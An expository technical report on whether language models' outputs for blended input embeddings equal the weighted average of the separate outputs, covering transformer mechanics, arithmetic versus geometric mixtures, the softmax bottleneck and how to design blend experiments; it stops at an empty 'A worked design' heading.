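# Do language models respond linearly to blended inputs? Testing whether the output for a mix of texts equals the average of the separate outputs

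## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Unlike words, vectors can be averaged. The average of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" doesn't correspond to any English word, but the network can still process it and return a probability distribution.

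The model responds linearly to blended inputs if that distribution is always the average of the two it produces for "apples" and "bananas" on their own, in the same proportions as the input. A blend is a weighted average of the input vectors of two or more tokens or texts, with weights that sum to 1. These tokens or texts are the blend's components, and the share of each component is its mixture weight, or w.

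### One prompt on its way through a transformer

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split the prompt "Are apples red?" into "Are", "apples", "red" and "?". The model has a table called the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the rows for these four tokens, which are their embeddings. To represent word order, some transformers add a vector for each token's position to its embedding, while others rotate vectors inside the attention layers by an angle that depends on the position.

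Each of the four positions now carries a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it this way. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

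Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each head computes. At the position of "?", the head forms a query vector from the stream and compares it, by a dot product, with a key vector from each position up to and including its own. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of vectors from those positions by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at "?". No information moves from later positions to earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

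The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the product, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

The intermediate vector is typically four times as long as the stream itself. Its entries, after the nonlinear function g, are the network's neurons.

Modern models apply a normalisation step before each block to keep the numbers in a steady range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

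After the last layer the model needs only the vector at the final position, here the "?". An unembedding matrix turns it into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In the notation of *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), the logit of a token y is the dot product of the final vector f(x) with a vector g(y) that belongs to that token (this g has nothing to do with the nonlinear function above). The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

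p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This is the next-token distribution. To write text, a program picks a token from it, appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again.

### The property

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Linear functions*, call a function f linear if

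f(αx + βy) = α f(x) + β f(y)

for all numbers α and β and all vectors x and y. A linear function plus a constant is affine, with the general form f(x) = Ax + b. Many people call affine functions linear too, a habit that Boyd and Vandenberghe put down, not very seriously, to ignorance. An affine function with a nonzero constant fails the equation above for most choices of α and β, but it satisfies the equation whenever α + β = 1. The reason is that the constant b then appears on the right-hand side as αb + βb, which is just b again.

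An affine function preserves averages but not necessarily sums. Temperature conversion is a familiar example. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so 10°C is 50°F and 30°C is 86°F. The average of the Celsius readings, 20°C, converts to 68°F, which is also the average of 50°F and 86°F. But their sum, 40°C, converts to 104°F, while 50 and 86 add up to 136.

This report says "linear" where a mathematician would say "affine". The difference doesn't matter for blends, because their weights sum to 1. A function that outputs next-token distributions can't be linear in the strict sense, because the probabilities in each distribution total 1, and a strictly linear function would have to give the sum of two inputs a list of probabilities that totals 2. An average of two distributions, however, is always a distribution.

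Let F stand for the model, from the input vector to the next-token distribution, and let x_A and x_B be the vectors of two components. The property in question is

F(w x_A + (1−w) x_B) = w F(x_A) + (1−w) F(x_B)

for every w between 0 and 1. In words, the output for the blend equals the average of the separate outputs, with the same weights as the input. At w = 1 and w = 0 the blend is simply one of its components, and the equation holds trivially. Those two ordinary runs are the endpoints. The right-hand side is the arithmetic mixture of the endpoint distributions, and it is also what one would observe by ignoring blends altogether, drawing component A with probability w and component B otherwise, running the model on ordinary text, and pooling the results over many draws.

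In the fruit example from *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave the model "Are ★ red?", where ★ is a single slot holding a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". The model's weights and architecture stay the same, although the averaged vector doesn't match the embedding of any known token. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when the slot holds "apples" and 0.1 when it holds "bananas". Linearity would then require 0.5 for an even blend and 0.66 for a blend that is 70 per cent apples. An output of 0.9 for the even blend would match apples alone. An output that put most of its probability on "Partly" would match neither fruit, unless one of them already favoured that word. The equation has to hold for every token in the vocabulary, so a correct figure for "Yes" is not enough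 to establish linearity.

A blend can have more than two components. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) writes the general case as e(p) = Σ p_i e_i, where e_i is the embedding of component i and p_i is its weight. If q_i is the next-token distribution when component i fills the slot as an ordinary token, and q(p) is the distribution for the blend, the property becomes q(p) = Σ p_i q_i.

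### Three places to blend

The equation doesn't specify what x is. At least three choices are reasonable, and they differ in how much of the network lies between the blend and the output.

The fruit example blends one position, the slot, and keeps the rest of the context ("Are", "red" and "?") the same in the blended run and both endpoint runs. Backour places the slot in the interior of a prompt, before the question, so that the answer has to depend on what the slot holds. The blended vector passes through every layer at its own position, and attention carries its influence to later positions.

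Alternatively, one can run two prompts separately through all the layers, take the final vector at the last position of each, and average those vectors. The prompts need not have anything in common, not even their length. Every layer has processed ordinary, unblended text, and only the unembedding and the softmax act on the blend. (This assumes that the vectors are taken after the last normalisation. Otherwise, that step acts on the blend too.) Backour uses this case as an idealisation. If a network carried a blend through all its layers in perfect proportion, the logits would be z(w) = w z_A + (1−w) z_B, where z_A and z_B are the logits at the endpoints, and any remaining distortion in the probabilities would come from the softmax.

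The most demanding choice is to blend two whole texts position by position, the first token of one with the first token of the other, and so on to the end. The texts must have the same number of tokens or be padded to equal length. The pairing is also rather arbitrary, because one extra word at the start of either text shifts every pair after it. No shared context remains, except where the texts happen to have the same token in the same position, and there the blend leaves the token's vector unchanged.

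Blending one position is a special case of blending whole texts. "Are apples red?" and "Are bananas red?" differ in one token, so averaging them at every position gives the prompt with the star. A model that was linear for all pairs of whole texts would therefore be linear for single slots too. The reverse does not hold, as the product xy shows. It is affine in x when y is fixed, and affine in y when x is fixed. But if x and y both move from 1 to 3, the product at the midpoint is 2 × 2 = 4, while the average of the products at the two ends, 1 and 9, is 5. Attention computes such products when it compares a query from one position with a key from another, so a model could in principle pass the test at each position separately and fail it when all positions change at once.

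*Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is an intermediate case. It starts from an ordinary prompt shared by several drafts, then feeds the model a blend of the drafts' latest tokens at every new position. Because of these differences, a finding about one kind of blend is weak evidence about another, and a claim that a model "is linear" or "is not linear" means little unless it specifies where the blending took place.

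### Who has reason to ask

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, often reason about sums of vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, such as the gender or royalty of a word, as a direction in vector space, so two features present together are represented by the sum of their vectors. Several popular tools also use linear operations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, and the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there.

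The residual stream is a sum of the layers' contributions, but this does not make the network as a whole linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that each contribution depends nonlinearly on the stream below it, so a vector added at one layer changes what all the later layers add. The sum therefore does not show that a model will respond linearly to blended inputs. Whether features combine by addition is a separate question from whether outputs average, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors themselves expect features to be nonlinear functions of the input.

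Designers of decoding methods, the procedures that turn next-token distributions into text, have a more practical interest. An autocomplete tool that offers k different drafts normally has to run the model k times for every new token. Shen and colleagues want to use one run for all k drafts, and they state the condition this relies on: f(Σ γ_i z_i) = Σ γ_i f(z_i). Here z_i is the embedding of the latest token in draft i, and the weights γ_i, each draft's share of the total probability, sum to 1. This is the property above with k components. If it fails badly, the single run cannot replace the k separate ones.

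Other methods blend inputs to keep information that ordinary decoding discards when it picks a single token at each step. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the chosen token's embedding with a weighted mix that also includes plausible alternatives, and feed that mix to the model as its next input. Such a method can be useful even if the output isn't an exact average, but the mixing helps only if the model responds to more than the most heavily weighted token.

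The word "superposition" has different meanings in these two literatures. In linear algebra it means a weighted sum, and Boyd and Vandenberghe call the defining equation of a linear function the superposition property. Shen and colleagues use it in that sense for a weighted combination of token embeddings. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, use it for a single input vector that encodes several search paths at once, and they borrow the image of superposed and collapsed states from quantum mechanics. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use it to mean that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. This can occur when the model processes ordinary text, without any averaging of inputs. To avoid confusion, this report calls a weighted average of inputs a blend and reserves "superposition" for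 features.

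## What exact linearity would require, and which average to compare with

A model that uses combinations of words can't respond linearly to blends of whole texts. Four two-word reviews are enough to prove it.

### Whole texts

If each word is one token, an equal blend of the reviews "not good" and "very bad" has the average of the vectors for "not" and "very" in the first position and the average of the vectors for "good" and "bad" in the second. An equal blend of "not bad" and "very good" has the same two vectors in the same positions. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same output.

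The same output would have to match two different averages. Suppose the prompt continues with a request for a verdict on the review, and the model's probability of a negative verdict is 0.90 for "not good", 0.95 for "very bad", 0.20 for "not bad" and 0.05 for "very good" (the figures are invented). The arithmetic mixture is 0.925 for "not good" and "very bad", and 0.125 for "not bad" and "very good". An output of 0.525, halfway between, misses each target by 0.40, and any other output misses one of them by more. Training and extra layers can't help, because the input no longer contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

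In the notation of the previous section, exact linearity would require

F(not good) + F(very bad) = F(not bad) + F(very good)

This means replacing "good" with "bad" must change the output by the same amount after "not" as after "very". In the invented figures, the replacement raises the probability of a negative verdict by 0.90 after "very" and lowers it by 0.70 after "not". A model that satisfied the equation for every set of texts would have to compute each probability as a constant plus one contribution from the word at each position, so it could not handle negation or any other case in which one word changes the effect of another.

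A researcher can calculate the unavoidable error for a given set of texts from ordinary runs, before making any blend. It equals the sum of the outputs for one pair minus the sum for the other, divided by four: (0.90 + 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.05) / 4 = 0.40. At least one of the two blends must be wrong by that much or more. If the words barely interact, the result is close to zero, and this argument doesn't rule out a nearly linear response.

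The two blends are the same only when the weights are equal. At 70 to 30, "good" has a share of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. But linearity has to hold at every weight, including 0.5. The problem is worse for longer texts. With two alternative words at each of ten positions, there are 1,024 possible texts, but a blend of any number of them contains only ten shares, one per position, and no information about which words occurred together.

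All of this applies to blends of the input vectors. After attention has run, the vector for "good" can contain information about the "not" or "very" before it, so averages taken at a later layer need not be equal.

### One slot

When the texts differ in a single position, blending them loses no information about which tokens occurred together. For two tokens in one fixed context, exact linearity is always possible in principle, because a straight line can join any two outputs. Linearity becomes a constraint only when it must hold across the whole vocabulary in the same context.

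Imagine a table with one row for each token that could fill the slot, where each row lists the next-token distribution the model returns for that token. If the model responded linearly to every blend in the slot, each row would have to be an affine function of the token's embedding,

q_i = A e_i + b

with the same A and b throughout. An embedding with d entries then leaves room for at most d + 1 independent rows, and every other row is a weighted sum of those. In the terms of linear algebra, the table has a rank of at most d + 1. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained models with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For a linear model of that shape, the rank could not exceed 4,097, although a table of that size could have a rank of up to 49,152.

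This obstacle is much weaker than the one for whole texts. If the prompt asks for a colour, nearly all the probability goes to about a dozen words, so the table has a low rank, at least approximately. But a low rank isn't enough. The probability of "red" would also have to equal a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, with the same weights and constant for every token in the vocabulary.

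The rank limit also implies that some different blends collide. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 tokens can be split into two groups that have a blend in common. With thousands of dimensions, these collisions generally involve thousands of tokens, so they hardly matter for a test on pairs. But some small groups come close to colliding. Chang and McCallum (2022) note in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram. The diagonals of a parallelogram share a midpoint, so an even blend of "king" and "woman" lies near an even blend of "queen" and "man".

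Suppose the prompt is a question about whether the word in the slot means a male monarch, and the model's probability of "Yes" is 1 for "king" and 0 for the other three words. Linearity requires a probability of 0.5 for the blend of "king" and "woman" and 0 for the blend of "queen" and "man". If the parallelogram were exact, the two blends would be the same input, so the model would have to miss one of these values by at least 0.25. Real parallelograms are approximate, so a model could match both values, but only if its output changed steeply between two nearly identical inputs.

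### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

For a blend of final states, the logits are the exact average w z_A + (1−w) z_B. The softmax turns this into a different kind of average. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so z_A(y) = log q_A(y) + c_A, and likewise for B. Substituting these into the averaged logits and exponentiating gives

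p(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w q_B(y)^(1−w)

The constants cancel when the softmax divides by the total, leaving the geometric mixture. Backour uses this derivation to show that even a perfectly preserved blend would not produce the arithmetic mixture. *Maxout Networks* (2013) had already used the same fact to combine the predictions of the many sub-networks created by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. For a single softmax layer, one run with halved weights gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the sub-networks' predictions, but in deeper networks the result is only approximate.

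An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how far apart the two averages can be. Component A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and component B gives them 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Component B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic mixture, w = 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mixture, w = 0.5 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.322 |
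| Arithmetic mixture, w = 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.277 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mixture, w = 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.107 | 0.249 |

For the even geometric mixture, the square roots of the products are about 0.095, 0.095 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives the figures in the table. Token 3 has a probability of 0.09 under both components but more than three times that in the blend, because A nearly rules out one of the other tokens and B nearly rules out the other. If each component gave the other's most likely token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and added the difference to its own most likely token, the arithmetic mixture would stay the same, but the geometric mixture would give token 3 a probability of about 0.83.

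The arithmetic mixture gives some probability to any token that is possible under either component, while the geometric mixture favours tokens that are likely under both. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes the extreme case as a veto: if one component with a positive weight gives a token zero probability, the geometric mixture does too. A softmax never returns exactly zero, but it often returns very small probabilities. Statisticians call the two rules the linear and the logarithmic opinion pool because they first studied the rules as ways to merge experts' forecasts.

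In the rows for w = 0.7, token 1 is about 2.3 times as likely as token 2 in the arithmetic mixture and about 6 times as likely in the geometric mixture. The softmax exaggerates the majority component's lead, and the effect can compound when a method feeds the output back in as the next blend. A researcher who compared the output only with the arithmetic mixture might mistake this exaggeration for partial collapse in the layers below, even if those layers had preserved the blend perfectly.

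Some tests can't distinguish the two averages. In the fruit example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.9 for apples and 0.1 for bananas. If "No" has the remaining probability, both averages give 0.5 for an even blend. At 70 per cent apples, they give 0.66 and 0.71. If the endpoints are close, say 0.5 and 0.6, the averages differ by less than 0.001. A test that distinguishes the averages needs endpoints that are far apart, and preferably uneven weights or more than two possible answers.

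An output can also lie between the arithmetic and geometric mixtures. *q-Paths* (2021) describes a family of averages with an adjustable number q, which gives the arithmetic mixture at q = 0 and the geometric mixture at q = 1. The method raises each probability to the power 1 − q, takes the weighted average, raises the result to the power 1/(1 − q), and normalises. For the three tokens at w = 0.5 and q = 0.5, this gives about 0.430, 0.430 and 0.141. If some member of the family fits a model's output well, the fitted q would indicate which of the two mixtures the output resembles more.

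### What each average minimises

Each mixture is the best summary of its components under one version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The KL divergence between p and q is zero only when they are identical, and it generally changes when they are swapped. Lee and colleagues prove that, for components q_i, the arithmetic mixture is the p that minimises the weighted average of KL(q_i ‖ p), while the geometric mixture is the p that minimises the weighted average of KL(p ‖ q_i).

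The proofs are short. With m for the arithmetic mixture and g for the geometric one, the two objectives can be rewritten as

Σ w_i KL(q_i ‖ p) = KL(m ‖ p) + constant

Σ w_i KL(p ‖ q_i) = KL(p ‖ g) − log Z

where Z is the total by which the geometric mixture is normalised (0.28 in the even three-token case). Neither the constant nor Z depends on p, so the minimum lies at p = m in one case and at p = g in the other.

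The order of the arguments also explains the behaviour in the table. KL(q_i ‖ p) becomes very large if p gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under component i, so p has to cover every token that is likely under any component. KL(p ‖ q_i) becomes very large if p puts probability where component i has almost none, which pushes p towards tokens that all the components give some probability. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026), which merges several robots' beliefs about a target's location, calls these behaviours "zero-avoiding" and "zero-forcing". It also calls KL(p ‖ q_i) the reverse divergence, while Lee and colleagues call it the forward divergence, so it is safer to write out the formula.

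These results don't settle which average a model should match, because the choice depends on the order of the divergence's two arguments. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes this sensitivity to order as a drawback of asymmetric divergences.

### The reachability floor

Applying the softmax to the average of the two endpoint final states always produces the geometric mixture. There may be no final state that produces the arithmetic mixture. The final state has d entries, and the vocabulary usually has many times more tokens, so most distributions over the vocabulary don't correspond to any state.

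Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) introduced this argument in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They consider a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The model's logits form a table of the same shape. This table is the product of a matrix of final states and a matrix of output vectors, so its rank is at most d. Adding a separate constant to each row does not affect the softmax's output and changes the rank by at most 1. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must therefore get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a high rank because context matters so much. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history.

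Their remedy was to compute several softmaxes from different states and average the probabilities, which is an arithmetic mixture. They compared it with averaging the states before a single softmax, which is a geometric mixture and leaves the rank limit in place. In *Understanding the Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS)*, Smerity demonstrated the difference on a small example with untrained random weights, 32 dimensions, 1,000 words and 2,048 random contexts. The table of outputs had a measured rank of 34 with either an ordinary softmax or averaged states (Smerity attributes the excess over 32 or 33 to numerical error). With averaged probabilities, the rank rose to 629 for two softmaxes and 997 for five. Averaging just two distributions that a softmax can produce can therefore give one that no single softmax can.

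The parallelogram from the single-slot case shows what this means for one output. Chang and McCallum gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a sentence about a jester who has to choose between bowing to a woman and bowing to a king. The next word should be "woman" or "king", but GPT-2 gave "king" 0.70, "queen" 0.15 and "woman" only 0.05. If the output vectors of the four words form an exact parallelogram, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". After the softmax this becomes a rule about products:

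p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If one component predicts "king" and the other "woman", their arithmetic mixture can be 0.49 for each of these words and 0.01 each for "queen" and "man". The left side of the rule is then 0.24 and the right side is 0.0001, so no final state can produce this mixture. The closest reachable distribution, measured by KL(m ‖ p), gives each of the four words 0.25.

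Chang and McCallum prove that any exact linear dependency of this kind makes some sets of words impossible to rank at the top, whatever the size of the state. With approximate dependencies, the right ranking may be possible, but the margins must be small unless the state vector is very long.

More recent work suggests that such cases are exceptions. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to the top m tokens, and find that even a random output matrix can get their probabilities right for rather large values of m. An arithmetic mixture of two confident predictions has most of its probability on a handful of tokens, so a model should be able to come close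 to it in most cases. The bounds don't determine how close a particular model can come for a given pair of components, but one can measure this.

We can leave out the rest of the network and search for the final state h that brings p = softmax(W h) as close as possible to the arithmetic mixture m, where W is the unembedding matrix. If we measure closeness by KL(m ‖ p), the problem is convex, so gradient descent won't get stuck in a local minimum. The remaining error is the reachability floor. It is about 0.60 nats in the king and woman example, and zero in the three-token example as long as the three output vectors don't lie on one line.

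At the best state, the average output vector under the fitted distribution p* equals the average output vector under m. This is why the four words came out equal: a quarter of each has the same average vector as the original mixture. It also means that the model's error splits exactly into two parts,

KL(m ‖ p) = KL(m ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

where p is the output for the actual blend. The floor KL(m ‖ p*) is due to the output layer's limited range. The remainder is the part that a different final state could have removed.

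The last normalisation step complicates the search. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that this step places all final states on the surface of a sphere, apart from a learned scale and shift, and that the unembedding turns the sphere into an ellipsoid that contains all the model's logits on its surface. The average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. If the two states are at right angles, their even average has only 71 per cent of the original length. An ordinary run therefore can't produce even the geometric mixture exactly, unless the two components already agree. For a blend inserted before the last normalisation, a fair floor comes from searching only over states that the normalisation can return. This restricted search isn't convex, so it needs several starting points, and the exact split of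 the error no longer holds.

A low floor shows that a suitable final state exists, but it is not evidence that the network can produce that state, even on ordinary text. Godey and Artzi trained models on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can express this language perfectly, but with 576 dimensions and 131,072 symbols, their models failed to learn it at any learning rate tested.

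### When the arithmetic mixture is the right ideal

The arithmetic mixture is the right average if the weights are treated as beliefs about which token is in the slot. Suppose the slot contains one token, A with probability w and B otherwise, and the reader doesn't know which. By the law of total probability, each next token then has probability w q_A + (1−w) q_B. The geometric mixture would be wrong here. In the three-token example, it gives token 3 a probability of 0.322, but that probability is 0.09 whether the slot contains A or B, so not knowing which can't raise it.

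*Soft Thinking* (2025) uses this reading to justify feeding a model blends of the tokens it predicts. The exact probability of an answer is a sum over every possible chain of intermediate tokens, and the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. The method replaces the sum over each token with a single run on the average embedding. This is exact if the model responds linearly to the blend, so the justification assumes the linearity that this report examines.

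A reader should also update their beliefs about the slot on the text that follows it. Suppose that text mentions peeling, and the model gives it four times the probability after "bananas" as after "apples". A reader who began with equal beliefs in the two should then assign apples a probability of 0.2. With the earlier figures of 0.9 and 0.1 for "Yes", the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whereas the arithmetic mixture with the original weights gives 0.5. An ideal Bayesian reader would therefore fail the linearity test in this case.

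The correct answer is 0.5 if an experimenter wrote the sentence first and then filled the slot by tossing a coin, because the mention of peeling is then no evidence about how the coin landed. It is 0.26 if someone wrote the whole sentence with a particular fruit in mind. The two answers agree when the blend is the last token of the prompt, because no later text can give evidence about the fruit.

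When several positions are blended, as in the review example, the number halfway between the two targets makes sense if the blend represents a reader's beliefs about each word. A reader who is unsure about each word separately, with even odds between "not" and "very" and between "good" and "bad", should consider all four reviews equally likely. Averaging their outputs of 0.90, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 gives 0.525, the halfway number. That answer is linear in each position taken alone and consistent with everything the blended input records. It is a failure only if the intended belief ties the words together, such as "either 'not good' or 'very bad'", which the input cannot express.

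Methods that speak of beliefs don't always follow this logic. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* treats the model's predicted distribution as a prior and the token it samples as an observation, and computes the weights from both. Strictly, there is nothing left to be uncertain about once the token has been drawn. The formula does put most of the weight on the sampled token:

w_i = (H p_i + (β + 1 − H) y_i) / (β + 1)

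Here p_i is the predicted probability of token i, y_i is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, β is a setting, and H is the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) divided by its largest possible value. If the model gives two tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, H is only about 0.06. If β = 1 and the more likely token is sampled, the other token gets a weight of about 1 per cent.

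Zhuang, Liu and their co-authors also tried using the predicted probabilities directly as weights, as the law of total probability would suggest before a token is drawn. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 72.9 per cent with ordinary decoding to 61.0 per cent, while their own formula raised it to 74.2 per cent. If the model treated the weights as probabilities, its accuracy should not have fallen so much, though accuracy over long stretches of generated text isn't a direct test of linearity.

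Ordinary training does not require a model's output for a blend to equal the average of the separate outputs. Every training input is a sequence of real tokens, so the objective never scores the output for a blend, and many different responses to blends would fit the training data equally well. A blend of "apples" and "bananas" could just as reasonably stand for a mixed bowl, or for a fruit with some properties of each, and "Partly" would then be a better answer than any average of "Yes" and "No".

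*SofT-GRPO* (2025), on training models to reason with blended tokens, suggests that models can process blends without extra training because the blends lie within the convex hull of the embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. But every blend lies there by definition, including blends far from any input the model was trained on, and the same paper links degraded or repetitive reasoning to blends outside the range of the model's training. For a model trained only on text, the arithmetic mixture is a standard that the researcher imposes. The geometric mixture has a narrower use, as a prediction of what the output would be if everything before the softmax were linear.

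## How to build the blended input and its controls

To compare a model with either average, a researcher needs at least three runs, one for the blend and one for each endpoint. The comparison is meaningful only if the blended vectors are the sole difference between the runs, and most of the work goes into ensuring this.

### Where to blend

A single slot in a fixed prompt is the best place to start, because blending there tests every layer and avoids the collisions that affect whole texts. If the slot is the last token, the correct weights don't depend on later text, but the test covers only the model's next-word prediction. If the slot comes earlier, the prompt can end with any question about it, and the test also covers the attention that moves information from the slot to the final position.

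Blends of two whole texts are harder to interpret. As with the four reviews, some error is unavoidable, so it is worth calculating that minimum from ordinary runs first. The researcher also has to decide what the blend represents. It has two endpoints if it represents "one of these two texts", but an endpoint for every combination of tokens if it represents separate uncertainty at each position. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) used the second interpretation in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*. Diffusion language models start from masked positions and fill in several at a time, and the researchers put blends in up to four of these positions at once. Each position could hold one of three candidate tokens or the mask, so four positions required up to 4⁴ = 256 ordinary runs. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of positions,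 they limited the comparison to 70 short prompts.

A third option is to run both texts through the first few layers, blend the residual streams there, and let the remaining layers process the result. Repeating this at different depths helps locate the layers that respond nonlinearly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended only the last position, after the first layer. They ran prompt A and replaced the vector at its last position with a blend of the last-position vectors from A and B, so the earlier positions still held prompt A.

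This affects the choice of endpoint. Some of their pairs differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". For these pairs, giving B all the weight reproduces the ordinary run on B. It doesn't for their 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, because the later layers still use the rest of A, so the correct endpoint for those pairs is a run on A with B's vector inserted.

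Both vectors in a blend must come from the same layer. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the states after the last layer have an average length of about 45, while the input embeddings average about 3. An equal-weight average of the two would consist almost entirely of the last-layer state. Scaling that state down would fix its length, but its direction would still be unusual for an input.

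### Which tokens and texts to pair

Each component in a slot should be a single token. The embedding matrix has no single row for a word that the tokenizer splits, and a two-token word would also shift everything after the slot by one position. Many tokenizers use different tokens for "lava" at the start of a text and "lava" after a space, so a word can be one token in one place and two in the other. The safest check is to tokenize both complete prompts and confirm that they differ in exactly one position.

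Whole texts need the same number of tokens to be blended. In one analysis, Kawamura and colleagues kept only the prompts in which both possible answers had as many tokens as there were masked positions. Since tokenizers differ, pairs that have equal token counts for one model may not for another.

Padding the shorter text is a poor substitute. An attention mask normally excludes padding, but the mask is either on or off at each position, so there is no standard way to make a position 30 per cent padding. Marro and colleagues describe a version of attention in which a token can count as a fraction of a token, but this changes the attention formula as well as the input. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* takes instructions of 3 to 16 words, stretches each sequence of embeddings to the length of the longest, and averages the results. Stretching generally creates vectors that lie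 between those of neighbouring tokens, so a stretched prompt isn't ordinary text even before blending. A test of linearity would therefore have to use the stretched prompts, each run on its own, as its endpoints.

Input to many models begins with a special start token, and input to chat models also follows a template, fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Both texts should have these tokens in the same positions, so that blending leaves them unchanged. Otherwise the blend mixes formatting marks with content, and a strange output could be due to the damaged template. Testing texts that differ in one position, then two, four and so on, also shows how quickly the error grows.

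### Which weights to use

Spacing the blend weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 points, including both endpoints and the midpoint. Janiak and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced weights, which give a smoother curve but skip 0.5. A coarse grid can mislead because a model that switches abruptly from one answer to the other may still match a linear model at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Blends that arise during text generation are a poor source of weights. Methods such as Soft Thinking feed the model soft tokens, meaning blends weighted by its own predicted probabilities. The model is usually confident, so most of these are nearly pure. In Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, the weights had an average entropy of 0.10 nats for Qwen2-1.5B and 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B. For a blend of two tokens, these figures correspond to weights of about 98 to 2 and 96 to 4.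 An even blend of two has an entropy of 0.69. (The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so some soft tokens were much more mixed.)

A 98 to 2 blend barely distinguishes a linear model from one that ignores the minor component, because both would give almost the same output as for the main component alone. To avoid this problem, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested equal-weight blends of randomly chosen tokens. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took soft tokens from real reasoning traces but set the weights of the two leading tokens to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand.

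A 0.6/0.4 blend tests whether the token with the larger weight dominates the output. At 0.5/0.5 the weights are equal, so a one-sided output means that something else favours one token. Running both 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 separates these two explanations, because a token that dominates both times must do so for some reason other than its larger weight.

With three components, the grid becomes a triangle. Backour used 325 three-way mixtures, the number of points in a triangular grid with steps of 1/24.

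### A worked design

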